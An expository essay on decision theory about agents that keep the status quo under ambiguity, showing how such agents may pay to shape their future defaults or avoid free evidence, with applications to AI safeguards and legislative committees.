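# How agents that defer to the status quo may shape their own future defaults

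## What is an agent that defers to the status quo?

An agent that defers to the status quo keeps its current option unless it finds clear grounds for replacing it. Decision theorists study a precise version in which the agent treats several probability distributions as plausible and switches only if the alternative is better under all of them. The economist Truman Bewley proposed this rule in 1986 to describe how people choose when they do not know the odds. Economists have since used it to study financial markets, and psychologists have used similar ideas to explain why people are reluctant to give up what they own. Computer scientists have built similar rules into systems that should not act on a bad guess.

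Under such a rule, the agent's choice depends heavily on which option is the current one. An agent that makes many decisions over time can often influence which option that is, and it is not obvious whether the rule gives it a reason to try.

### Several models, incomplete preferences

Textbook decision theory gives an agent one probability distribution over the possible states of the world and one utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the option's expected utility. It then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Of any two options, either one has the higher expected utility or they tie, so the agent can always rank them. Economists call such a ranking complete.

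A single probability distribution is hard to justify when there is little evidence. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as at a fair roulette wheel, from uncertainty, where they are not, as when investing in a new industry. In 1921 he built a theory of profit on the idea that entrepreneurs take on uncertain investments. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, set out to formalize Knight's distinction. In this theory, an agent facing uncertainty holds a set of probability distributions, each of which is a model.

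Such a set can come from data. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) estimate from past records how a system responds to each action, then keep every distribution within a stated error of the estimate. A set can also come from people who disagree. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes a panel of experts who hold different probabilities. The panel prefers one option to another only when all its members do, so it behaves like one agent whose models are the experts' distributions and all their weighted averages.

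When the models disagree about which of two options has the higher expected utility, the agent faces ambiguity and its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it ranks neither option above the other. This differs from indifference. An extra dollar of salary would make you prefer one of two jobs if you were exactly indifferent between them, but probably not if you couldn't compare them. The economist Michael Mandler makes the point in *Economics without Preferences* (2025) that improving one of two incomparable options need not make it the better one.

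Gaps in a ranking can also come from values. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, describe a person who values a mug at somewhere between $5 and $10, with no exact figure. Bewley's agents have settled values, so their rankings have gaps only because their models differ. Experiments suggest that real people also have gaps in their rankings when they choose under uncertainty. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found that even flexible theories that assume complete preferences often failed to account for choices that departed from standard expected utility.

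### The inertia rule

An agent with an incomplete ranking may still have to choose between options it has not ranked. Bewley therefore added an assumption, which he called inertia, that there is a status quo and the agent leaves it only for an alternative it prefers. The central problem of *Knightian decision theory. I*, the version that appeared in 2002, is to make inertia precise and defend it as rational, and Bewley offers three formulations of it.

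Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, restate the basic rule formally. Write P for the set of models, d for the default (the status quo option), a for an alternative, and E_p[x] for the expected utility of option x under model p. Then:

Switch from d to a if and only if E_p[a] > E_p[d] for every p in P.

This is the inertia rule, and an agent that follows it is an inertial agent. The agent switches only if the change is better under every model in P. *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* (Rigotti and Shannon, 2005) points out that the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility if P contains only one model. Adding models can make switching rarer but never more common, because the change must be better under each new model too.

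The rule leaves open which alternative to take when several beat the default. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) adds a second step to settle this, in which the agent combines the expected utilities from all its models into one score for each alternative and takes the one with the highest score.

### A sure 5 against a bet

Suppose an agent can have a sure payment of 5 or a bet that pays 10 if it wins and 2 if it loses. Payments and utilities are the same thing here, to keep the arithmetic simple. The agent thinks the chance of winning, p, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Under the model with chance p, the bet is worth

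10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

The bet is worth 2.8 at the pessimistic end and 9.2 at the optimistic end. It matches the sure payment of 5 when p is 0.375, and is worth more than the sure payment only in models where p is higher.

If the sure payment is the default, the agent keeps it, because the bet is worth only 2.8 under the model with p = 0.1. If the bet is the default, the agent keeps the bet, because it is worth 9.2 under the model with p = 0.9. The options, models and utilities are the same in both cases, so the agent's choice differs only because the default does.

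The same holds for any sure payment between 2.8 and 9.2. An agent that holds the bet will not sell it for 9, and an agent that holds a sure 3 will not trade it for the bet. Better evidence can narrow this range. If the agent learned that p is at least 0.4, the bet would be worth at least 5.2 under every remaining model, so the agent would choose the bet over a sure 5 regardless of which of the two it started with.

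People sometimes behave this way too. Ortoleva describes an experiment by Roca and co-workers (2006), who gave people one option and then offered to exchange it for another. Subjects tended to keep what they had, even when it was a gamble with unknown odds and the alternatives had known odds. Making the gamble the default thus reversed people's well-documented tendency to avoid unknown odds.

Some rules are even more cautious than the inertia rule. Suppose the agent holds the bet and someone offers to swap it for the same bet plus a bonus of 1. The new package is worth exactly 1 more under every model, so an inertial agent takes it. Echenique and colleagues study a stricter rule, which compares the worst case for the alternative with the best case for the default. Under that rule the agent refuses the bonus, because the package is worth 3.8 at worst and the plain bet is worth 9.2 at best.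 Petrik and colleagues criticise a common test in machine learning on similar grounds, because the course of action already in use can fail the test against itself when the models differ enough.

### Is it rational?

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that they leave an agent open to exploitation. Philosophers usually argue this with a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can get that person to swap C for B, B for A, and then A for C again, charging a fee for each swap.

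An inertial agent's choices can form such a circle. In the example above, an agent holding 5 declines the bet, an agent holding the bet declines 6, and an agent holding 5 accepts 6. Read as preferences, these choices rank 5 above the bet, the bet above 6, and 6 above 5. But nobody can make money from this agent, because a trader would have to move it from 6 to the bet and then from the bet to 5, and it refuses both trades. An agent with the same models that settled ambiguous choices arbitrarily might accept both trades and end up with 5 after starting with 6.

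Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, defends agents that defer to the status quo by showing that incomplete preferences can produce intransitive choices without exposing the agent to exploitation. Behavioural economists usually explain attachment to the status quo by preferences that shift with what a person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, points out that one fixed set of incomplete preferences can explain the same behaviour, and that there is then no reason to expect people to grow out of it.

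However, Mandler's 2005 result justifies keeping to the status quo only in simple settings. An agent that holds several things at once and considers trades one at a time can miss improvements. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has two models and is offered two trades. The first gains 7 under model A and loses 5 under model B, and the second loses 5 under A and gains 7 under B. The agent declines each trade because it loses under one of the models. Together, the trades would have gained 2 under both models, so the agent has passed up an improvement, though nobody has exploited it.

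*Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) gives some indication of how often this would happen. It splits rational choice into evaluation, where a person works out which options are better, and implementation, where the person needs some policy for choosing when evaluation gives no answer. Keeping the status quo is one such policy. In the accompanying simulations, pairs of traders had identical incomplete preferences and received identical offers over 50 rounds, with a million runs for each comparison. Each trader held two goods and could swap one per round. Traders who kept the status quo often ended up definitely better off than traders who chose at random, and definitely worse off only 0.24% of the time.

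A policy of treating earlier choices as binding precedents did slightly better than keeping the status quo, beating it in 0.34% of runs and never losing to it. But this policy needs a good memory. When traders had a 1% chance of forgetting each precedent in each round, keeping the status quo won some of the comparisons, and at 10% its advantage was much larger. So the flaw Mandler identified is real but looks small, at least for random offers and bundles of two goods. It could be larger if the offers came from someone who understood the agent's blind spots.

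Sher and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people are cautious in this way. They asked undergraduates to put a price on a university mug, and analysed 464 answers. People who imagined owning the mug wanted $11.23 on average to sell it, while people who imagined buying it would pay $7.02. A smaller gap appeared among people who owned nothing and chose between the mug and cash. They valued the mug at $9.50 when the question was about taking the money and $7.36 when it was about taking the mug. Reluctance to commit when the value is unclear explains both gaps. The usual explanation for the first gap, that owners dread losing what they have, does not obviously explain the second.

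### Why build an AI agent this way?

An AI agent that acts on its single best guess can do damage, some of it permanent, when the guess is wrong. Requiring an action to be acceptable under every plausible model is a natural safeguard, provided the default is harmless.

In *SafeCommit*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) propose a safeguard of this kind for agents that rely on stored memories. In their example, a user asks an agent to delete temporary files, and its memory lists a certain folder as disposable, but someone may since have turned that folder into a link to shared results. The agent's controller keeps a list of such possibilities and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. Otherwise the agent runs a quick check, such as looking up who owns the folder, or falls back on waiting, asking for approval or doing nothing. This safeguard is similar to the inertia rule but differs in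 that the controller checks whether an action is safe in each possibility instead of comparing expected utilities.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the idea in a simulator. An agent that trusted its most plausible reading of the evidence took an unsafe action in 41.2% of episodes. When an action had to be safe under every reading the agent retained, the unsafe rate fell to 2.5%, but the agent fell back on its default in 52.8% of episodes. Letting it run checks first removed the fallbacks and left the unsafe rate at 2.6%. The episodes were artificial, and the truth was always among the candidate readings, so little can be inferred from these figures about deployed agents. They do give a sense of how much an agent can lose by keeping to its default when it has no way to gather evidence.

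Petrik and colleagues apply the unanimity idea to whole policies, which are rules for what a system does in each situation. A hospital or company already has a policy, and its managers do not want to replace it with an untested one. The method looks for a policy that does at least as well as the current one under every plausible model, and returns the current one if it finds no improvement. It can also choose randomly between policies. In one example with two models, one alternative gains 1 point over the current policy under the first model and nothing under the second, and the other does the reverse. Choosing between them by coin flip gains half a point on average under both models.

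Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, start instead from human preferences. They note that developers often train AI systems by asking people which of two answers they prefer, with no option to say that the two are incomparable. People who have to choose anyway may answer differently on different days, and the system then models them as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues want systems that can represent two options as incomparable, and that do nothing or hand the decision to a human in such cases. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that, under a suitable choice rule, an agent can avoid exploitation while some of its options stay incomparable, however many choices it faces.

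Each of these safeguards is only as good as its default. Petrik and colleagues use the organisation's existing policy as the default. In Akewar and Ranjan's work, designers write the fallback in advance. Ortoleva gives the agent a separate preference ranking for every possible status quo, but the theory does not determine which status quo the agent will have. Bewley's rule likewise specifies what to do with a default but not where the default comes from.

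This hardly matters for a single decision, since the agent cannot change where it starts. But an agent that acts repeatedly may be able to affect its later starting points, whether the default is the arrangement in force, a designer's fallback or the result of doing nothing. The starting point can make a large difference. If the chance of winning the bet is really 0.9, an inertial agent that starts with the sure 5 gives up 4.2 in expectation, while one that starts with the bet gives up nothing. Default-shaping is acting now to change which default will hold later. Does following the inertia rule give an agent a reason to shape its defaults?

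## Why would such an agent act before ambiguity arises?

When all of an agent's models support an option now, but the agent expects them to conflict over it later, it has a reason to make that option its default now, because once the models conflict it will keep whatever default it has. Hardly anyone has published on this exact question, so the example below is new, although its parts are standard.

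### A two-period example

An agent will end up with either X, which is worth 5, or Y, which is worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. The coin is fair in every model, so Y's expected value is always 6.

The agent's models give different probabilities for an event M that has nothing to do with the coin, such as rain having fallen in Lisbon on a certain day in 1850. The agent knows so little about M that these probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9. Neither payment depends on M, so the differences are harmless at first.

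In period 1 the agent holds X and can switch to Y. Someone then tosses the coin out of sight and tells the agent whether the coin and M match. They match if the coin landed heads and M happened, or if the coin landed tails and M didn't happen. In period 2 the agent can switch again, and then it collects the payment from the option it holds. Neither option pays anything in period 1.

Consider a model that gives M a chance of m. The coin and M are independent, so heads and M occur together with probability m/2, and tails without M occurs with probability (1 − m)/2. These add up to 1/2, which means that every model gives a match the same chance as no match. Bayes' rule then gives:

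P(heads | match) = (m/2) / (1/2) = m

P(heads | no match) = ((1 − m)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − m

Since m ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so does 1 − m. Before the signal, the chance of heads is exactly 0.5 under every model. Afterwards, it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the models, whichever answer the agent hears. Y is now the same as the bet offered against a sure 5 in the earlier example, worth 2.8 at one extreme and 9.2 at the other.

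| Value of Y | If M has a chance of 0.1 | If M has a chance of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 6 | 6 |
| After a match | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| After no match | 9.2 | 2.8 |

The signal works like a tip from an informant who has seen the coin and either always tells the truth or always lies. If M stands for the informant being honest, a match is the same as the informant saying "heads". Some of the agent's models treat the informant as probably honest and others as probably lying, so the tip raises the probability of heads in the first group and lowers it in the second.

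Statisticians call this effect dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains it with a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. White takes a statement you know nothing about and its negation, and writes the true one on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. He then paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with the statement facing up. The chance of heads was 0.5 before you looked. Now it equals the chance that the statement is true, which for all you know could be anything from 0 to 1.

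So in period 2, the agent keeps whatever it holds. If it still holds X, it gets 5. If it switched to Y in period 1, its position before the signal is worth 6 under every model. Making Y the default early is therefore worth 1 under every model, even though the agent could still switch to Y later.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

Suppose that switching costs 0.5 in period 1 and nothing in period 2. The agent could avoid the cost by waiting, but whether it switches in period 1 anyway depends on how it plans. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes three ways of planning. A myopic agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. A naive agent picks a good plan and starts to follow it without considering whether it will stick to that plan. An agent that uses backward induction, which philosophers also call sophisticated, works out what it would choose at the end, then takes that choice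 as given when it decides what to do at the beginning.

The naive agent waits, because for every plan that starts with paying 0.5, another plan starts with waiting, ends with the same option, and is worth 0.5 more under every model. For example, the agent might plan to wait and then take Y, which is worth 6. But when the signal arrives, its models disagree, so it keeps X and gets 5.

The sophisticated agent predicts that if it waits, it will end up with X, worth 5, and if it pays, it will end up with Y, worth 5.5 after the fee. Paying is better under every model, so the inertia rule requires the agent to pay, even if it has no special liking for Y and no separate wish to control its future.

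The myopic agent also pays, but only because it compares Y minus the fee with X and ignores what comes next. When there is no signal, it still pays, while the sophisticated agent waits. In that case Y is still worth 6 under every model in period 2, so an agent that waits will switch for free and get 6, while one that moves early gets nothing extra for the fee.

| Expected payment, less any fee | With the signal | Without the signal |
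|---|---|---|
| Myopic agent | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Naive agent | 5 | 6 |
| Sophisticated agent | 5.5 | 6 |

This comparison would also help an observer identify default-shaping. Agents often switch early because they like the new option better, so an early switch alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if an agent accepts an extra loss to switch early, but only when it expects a confusing signal.

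These are expected values, and the sophisticated agent can still be unlucky. If the coin lands tails, it ends up with 1.5 after the fee, while the naive agent has 5. If the coin lands heads, it ends up with 9.5. Before the toss, the early switch is worth its fee in expectation under every model.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) illustrates sophisticated choice with Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song would make him jump overboard. He would most like to stay untied and remain on the ship, but he knows that this won't happen, so he has himself tied to the mast. The inertial agent likewise gives something up to limit what its later self will do. Its later self, however, will still be sane, with the same values, the same rule and more evidence.

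*Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. In period 2 the agent can reach both X and Y, and switching is free, so by this standard it should choose the same option whichever one it holds. An inertial agent doesn't, because its choice depends on which option is already in place. Oddly, it still ignores the fact that every model favoured Y a moment earlier. If it could carry that judgement forward as a plan, it could wait and still end up with Y.

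Bewley (1987) applied the theory to decisions spread over time in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, where a program of action is maximal if the agent prefers no other program to it. The naive agent ends up holding X throughout, which is not maximal because waiting and then taking Y is worth 1 more under every model. The sophisticated agent takes the best course it can trust itself to carry out, but when there is a fee, this isn't maximal either, since waiting and then taking Y would save 0.5.

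The sophisticated agent would give up any amount below 1 to switch early. If it couldn't switch early, it would give up any amount below 1 to avoid the signal, because without the signal it would take Y in period 2 and get 6 instead of 5. Switching early and blocking the signal are substitutes. If switching early reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5, blocking the signal is worth at most 0.5 to it, and if switching early is free, blocking the signal is worth nothing. So an agent has less reason to avoid evidence when it can easily shape its defaults.

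### When does the incentive arise?

The agent in the example has a reason to shape its default because its models agree now, it expects them to disagree later, its current actions affect its later default, and it looks ahead. Changing the example shows how much that reason depends on each condition.

Suppose first that the signal has already arrived in period 1, so the models already disagree about Y. Switching to Y would still change the default for period 2, but under the most pessimistic model it would leave the agent with 2.8 instead of 5, so the agent won't switch even if switching is free. The inertia rule applies to acts that shape the default like any other act. If the models disagree about which option is better, they also disagree about which would be the better default. The agent can therefore shape its default only before the models start to disagree.

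Y can also be better than X under every model but only slightly better under some. Suppose that the chance of heads in period 1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across the models. Y is then worth between 5.2 and 6.8, which is still more than X under every model. Under the most pessimistic one, however, Y is worth only 0.2 more than X, so the agent won't switch early if the fee is 0.2 or more. If the chance of heads were 0.35 under one model, Y would be worth 4.8 under that model and the agent wouldn't switch early even without a fee. The agent therefore switches early only if Y's advantage over X exceeds the fee under every model.

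The kind of disagreement the agent expects also matters. The agent gets into trouble only because it learns whether M matched the coin without learning whether M happened. If it were going to learn how the coin landed, it would take Y after heads and X after tails, whichever one it held before, so its default wouldn't matter. Learning only whether M happened would also be harmless, since M is unrelated to the coin and Y would still be worth 6. Learning both whether M happened and whether it matched the coin would reveal how the coin landed, so the default wouldn't matter then either.

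The disagreement must also be wide enough to affect the choice. If M is between 0.4 and 0.6 in every model, the chance of heads after either answer is also between 0.4 and 0.6. Y is then worth at least 5.2, and the agent switches to it in period 2 anyway.

The result is more surprising when M ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 across the models. After a match, Y is worth between 4.4 and 6, so the models disagree and the agent keeps its default. After no match, Y is worth between 6 and 7.6, so the agent takes Y whatever its default was. If the agent waits, it therefore ends up with X after a match and Y after no match. Waiting is worth 5.5 under the model with m = 0.5, but 6.3 under the model with m = 0.3, where those are the best choices. Making Y the default early is worth 6 under both. Because the models disagree about the early switch, the agent waits, even if switching is free and every model ranked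 Y above X at the start.

A formula explains the difference. Write A for the set of answers after which the models disagree. After any other answer, the agent ends up with the same option whatever its default was, provided that later switching is free. Under a model p, the gain from making Y the default, before any fee, is therefore

Σ P_p(e) × (E_p[Y | e] − E_p[X | e]), summed over the answers e in A.

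If the models will disagree after every answer, the sum covers all the answers and equals E_p[Y] − E_p[X]. This is positive under every model, because the models initially agree that Y has the higher expected value. If they will disagree after only some answers, the sum omits the others and may be positive under one model and negative under another. Dilation is therefore the clearest case, because it produces disagreement whatever the answer is. Other kinds of evidence can also produce the incentive, but only if the sum is positive under every model.

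The agent's actions must also be able to change the default. Suppose a designer has fixed X as the fallback for all cases of disagreement. An agent that switched to Y in period 1 would return to X after the signal and would have wasted its fee. The agent would therefore have no reason to try to shape the default, but it would still have a reason to avoid evidence by blocking the signal, because without the signal there would be no disagreement and it could take Y.

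The default matters more the longer the agent's models disagree. The example has a single payment at the end. If the agent collected a payment every day, an early switch would affect every payment until better evidence brought the models back into agreement, which could take a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme case, called belief inertia, in which an agent's models cover every possible chance from 0 to 1. Ordinary evidence then shifts the individual models but never narrows the range. An agent in this state might keep its default indefinitely, so it would have had good reason to choose that default carefully beforehand.

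### Can free evidence be bad?

It seems strange that anyone would give something up to avoid information they could simply ignore. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with a single model never has a reason to do this. His theorem applies to free evidence, which the agent can get without giving anything up and which leaves the options and their outcomes unchanged. The ending of a detective novel isn't free evidence, because you would enjoy the novel less if a friend revealed it.

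The proof compares two ways of choosing. An agent that doesn't look at the evidence has to pick one option for all cases. An agent that looks can pick the best option for each answer. Write f(a, e) for the probability of answer e multiplied by the expected utility of option a given that answer. Then

Σ_e max_a f(a, e) ≥ max_a Σ_e f(a, e).

The left side is the value of looking and the right side is the value of not looking. In the example, an agent whose only model gives M a chance of 0.9 takes Y, worth 9.2, after a match and X, worth 5, after no match. A match has a chance of 1/2, so looking is worth 7.1 to the agent, compared with 6 for not looking. Looking is also worth 7.1 to an agent whose only model gives M a chance of 0.1, but that agent takes Y after no match and X after a match. The inertial agent has both models, yet it would give up some value to avoid a signal that an agent with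 either model alone would want to see.

Bradley and Steele credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), among others, with earlier examples of this kind of conflict, in which an agent with several models effectively pays to avoid free evidence. Their own version uses two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. Someone will draw a marble from an urn chosen by a fair coin flip. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, or decline and get 0.

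Before you know which urn it is, the chance of black is 0.5 and the bet is worth 1. Once you know, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold all the black marbles or none. The bet could then be worth anything from −1 to 3. Bradley and Steele consider an agent that always chooses the option with the best worst case, a rule called gamma-maximin. This agent would decline the bet after learning which urn it was, and get 0, so it would pay any amount below 1 not to learn.

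They explain the result by treating the agent's models as members of a committee. Mrs. Black is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and Mr. White is sure that they are all in the second. If either were in sole charge, learning would be worth 1.5, because that person would bet on the right urn and decline on the other. But they decide together, and if they know that the committee will decline whenever they disagree, both expect learning to be worth 0 and vote against it.

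The same reasoning applies to a committee that keeps the status quo whenever its members disagree. If declining is the status quo, this committee will also decline after seeing the evidence, so every member prefers not to see it. In both cases, the members agree to avoid the evidence because they can predict how the committee will settle their later disagreement.

Bradley and Steele study a more permissive rule, under which an agent may be unable to predict its own later choice. The rule excludes an option only when another option is better under every model. It permits the rest and doesn't settle which one the agent will take. After learning which urn it is, the agent might bet or decline. By Mrs. Black's reckoning, learning could therefore be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee later does. Paying a small fee not to learn is worth slightly less than 1. Neither learning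 nor paying is clearly better, so the agent may pay to avoid the evidence but doesn't have to.

Bradley and Steele prove that the permissive rule always allows an agent to accept free evidence. The best option under each model remains permissible after every answer, so under each model there is at least one way things could go in which learning is as good as not learning. The proof fails for an inertial agent. In the two-period example, an agent with X as its default may choose only X after the signal, so the models on which Y is better no longer affect its choice.

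In that example, only the inertial agent has a definite reason to give something up for a particular default. A gamma-maximin agent takes X after the signal even if it already holds Y, because Y could be worth as little as 2.8. It would give something up to avoid the signal, but it gains nothing by making Y its default. An agent that follows the permissive rule might take either option after the signal, whichever one it holds, so it has no need to secure a particular default. Incomplete preferences make the later disagreement possible, but the inertial agent shapes its default because it settles that disagreement by keeping what it already holds.

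The problem may instead be how the agent updates its beliefs. White argues that dilation conflicts with the reflection principle, under which your present confidence should match the confidence you expect to have later. The agent knows in advance that its range for heads will be 0.1 to 0.9 whichever answer comes, so by White's argument it should already have that range. If White is right, the agent faces ambiguity from the start, keeps X and has no reason to shape its default.

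The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each model satisfies reflection on its own. In the two-period example, the model with m = 0.9 puts the chance of heads at 0.9 after a match and 0.1 after no match, which average to the 0.5 it started with. The range is the same after both answers, but the models have swapped places within it, so the range alone leaves out something the agent knows. This reply seems right as a defense of the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't help the inertia rule, because the rule doesn't use what the range leaves out.

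So the problem is the choice rule, not the evidence. Under each model, the signal would help, or at least do no harm, if that model alone determined what the agent did afterwards. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) likewise treats the value of information as specific to each decision rule. Bradley and Steele conclude that it is too demanding to require that an agent with several models never pay to avoid free evidence. They require only that avoiding it never be the agent's sole permissible choice. A sophisticated inertial agent fails even this weaker test. Suppose the signal will arrive unless the agent pays 0.5 to block it, and the agent can't switch early. Paying is then better under every model, and the rule permits nothing else.

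Bradley and Steele argue that every plausible rule for agents with several models at least permits paying to avoid free evidence in some cases, so no other plausible rule would avoid the problem altogether. To restore a complete ranking of the options, some rules, including gamma-maximin, give up a principle called independence. Under this principle, if you prefer one prize to another, you should also prefer a lottery ticket for the first prize to an otherwise identical ticket for the second. An agent that reverses its preference between the tickets can end up paying to avoid evidence. Suppose it prefers the second ticket but knows it would take the first prize if it learned that it had won. It would then pay to choose its prize before the draw.

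An agent that follows the permissive rule settles its disagreements arbitrarily, so it has no reason to shape its defaults. But it gives up some of the protection that inertia provides and can trade itself into a worse position, as the earlier example showed. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains that Bewley introduced the inertia assumption to prevent agents with incomplete preferences from making a series of inconsistent decisions.

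## Do an agent's rival models fight over the next default?

An inertial agent leaves its default only if the change is better under every one of its models, so it behaves like a committee that needs a unanimous vote to change a policy. Economists have studied such committees in which each decision becomes the next status quo. They find that members often vote against changes they like because they expect to have trouble reversing them. An inertial agent that looks ahead may likewise refuse a change that is better under all its models now, because the change would leave it with a default that is worse under one of them later.

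### Committees that inherit their own decisions

*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) analyses a game in which two players, i and j, repeatedly choose between two policies, L and R. At the start of each period, conditions change and each player learns how much they currently like each policy. Then they vote. If both vote for the same policy, it takes effect; otherwise, the default stays in place. Whichever policy is in force becomes the default for the next period.

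Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in a working paper with the same title, illustrate the game with public spending. More than half of the US federal budget continues from year to year unless Congress changes it. All parties may want to spend more in a recession and less in a boom, but in normal times they disagree. Fiscal conservatives may therefore oppose extra spending in a recession because they fear that liberals will later veto a return to lower spending. Liberals may likewise oppose cuts in a boom, fearing that conservatives will veto any later increase.

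To see how far this fear distorts a vote, suppose that player k gets θ_k from policy R this period and −θ_k from policy L. Write V_k(R) for everything the player expects to get from the next period onwards if R is the default then, and V_k(L) for the same thing if L is the default. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the player gives to the next period relative to this one. Dziuda and Loeper assume that players vote as if their own vote decided the outcome. Player k then votes for R if

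θ_k + δV_k(R) > −θ_k + δV_k(L).

Rearranging this gives a cutoff. The player votes for R if θ_k is greater than

c_k = (δ/2)(V_k(L) − V_k(R)).

A player who doesn't care about the next default has a cutoff of 0 and votes for whichever policy is better now. A player who would rather have L as the default has a positive cutoff and votes for R only when R is better by a wide enough margin. A negative cutoff means the reverse.

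Which default a player wants depends only on the cases in which the players' votes will conflict. When both vote for the same policy, they get it whatever the default was. For example, a conservative might gain 10 from high spending in a recession and lose 1 from it in normal times, with recessions and normal times equally likely. If everyone will vote for high spending in a recession, the default matters only in normal times, so the conservative wants low spending as the default, even though high spending would bring them an average gain of 4.5.

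Dziuda and Loeper express this by writing the cutoff as an average over conflicts:

c_k = δ × E[(c_k − θ_k) × D],

where D is 1 if the votes conflict next period and 0 if they don't. The cutoff also appears on the right-hand side because a default that survives the next period becomes the default for the period after that.

### How a small difference grows

In one case in the 2011 paper, player i's preference for R averages 1, player j's averages 0.01, and δ is 0.95. Each period, a random shock from a standard normal distribution moves both preferences by the same amount. Both players like R on average, and i's preference for it is always 0.99 higher than j's. They prefer different policies only when the shock falls between −1 and −0.01, which has a probability of 0.34.

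The distortion is easiest to follow by working backwards from the last period. In an earlier version with a limited number of periods, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) show that players vote sincerely in the last period, when no later default is at stake. Their conflicts in that period determine the cutoffs for the period before it, and so on. For the case above, this method gives the following results.

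| Periods left | Player i's cutoff | Player j's cutoff | Chance that the votes conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 4 | −0.40 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Very many | −3.44 | 1.11 | 0.86 |

Player j prefers R in just over half of all periods but votes for it only 14% of the time when many periods are left. Player i prefers L in 16% of periods and almost never votes for it.

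For the game without a last period, the 2011 paper reports a smaller distortion, with cutoffs of about −1.25 and 0.8 and a 0.77 chance that the votes conflict. But these cutoffs don't satisfy the paper's own equation. Putting them into the right-hand side gives −1.41 and 0.83, and repeating the substitution leads to the values in the bottom row of the table. With either set of cutoffs, the players vote for different policies more than twice as often as they prefer different policies.

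Subtracting player i's equation from player j's shows why the effect is so large. If P is the chance that the votes conflict, the players vote as if the gap between them were

0.99 / (1 − 0.95P)

instead of 0.99. More conflict widens this gap, and a wider gap produces more conflict. In the bottom row of the table, the players vote as if they were more than five times as far apart as they really are.

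With very patient players, this can end in gridlock, where the policy never changes even though both players sometimes prefer the alternative. The 2011 paper proves this for players whose preferences are far enough apart. The 2016 article adds that gridlock can also occur between players with arbitrarily similar preferences, if they are patient enough. Gridlock occurs because each player's caution makes the default last longer, which gives the other player more reason to be cautious. Patience alone wouldn't cause it. If the other player's cutoff stayed fixed, the default would eventually change, which would limit how much anyone would give up for it.

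In some versions of the game, the level of conflict can also depend on what the players expect, so that expecting either low or high conflict brings it about. When one player always leans further towards R than the other, both are better off with less conflict.

### Wider consent and fixed defaults

The distortion disappears under simple majority rule if the voters line up from left to right. The voter in the middle then decides every move in either direction and can reverse it later, so this voter has no reason to guard a default. A rule that requires more consent gives vetoes to two voters, one on each side of the middle. *Voting Rules in a Changing Environment* (Loeper and Dziuda, 2014) explains that the policy in place then determines whose vote is decisive, so voters lean towards policies that will keep their own votes decisive. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), which grew out of that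 paper, finds that the distortion increases when the rule requires more consensus, when conditions are more volatile, and when voters expect future policymakers to be further apart.

Making a policy easier to adopt than to abandon can mean that it is almost never adopted. Dziuda and Loeper consider three voters choosing between policies L and R. Two have preferences for R that average 0.3 and −0.5, and the third leans further towards L. Under simple majority rule, L is in force 69% of the time. Under a second rule, adopting R still takes two votes but abandoning it takes all three. If everyone voted sincerely under this rule, L would be in force only 55% of the time. But if voters look ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9, L is in force 99.96% of the time, because the middle voter hardly ever agrees to adopt a policy that is so hard to abandon. A safety rule that lets a majority of an agent's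 models pause a machine but requires all of them to restart it could fail in the same way, so that the machine almost never pauses.

If someone outside the committee fixes the default for every period, the players vote sincerely again because today's vote no longer affects tomorrow's default. The difference between V_k(L) and V_k(R) drops out, and every cutoff is 0. Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, have much the same effect if they apply automatically. Britain's income tax, for example, lapses unless Parliament votes for it again each year. Dziuda and Loeper argue for sunset clauses on the grounds that they make legislators more willing to pass new laws, whereas the usual argument is that they force legislators to review old ones.

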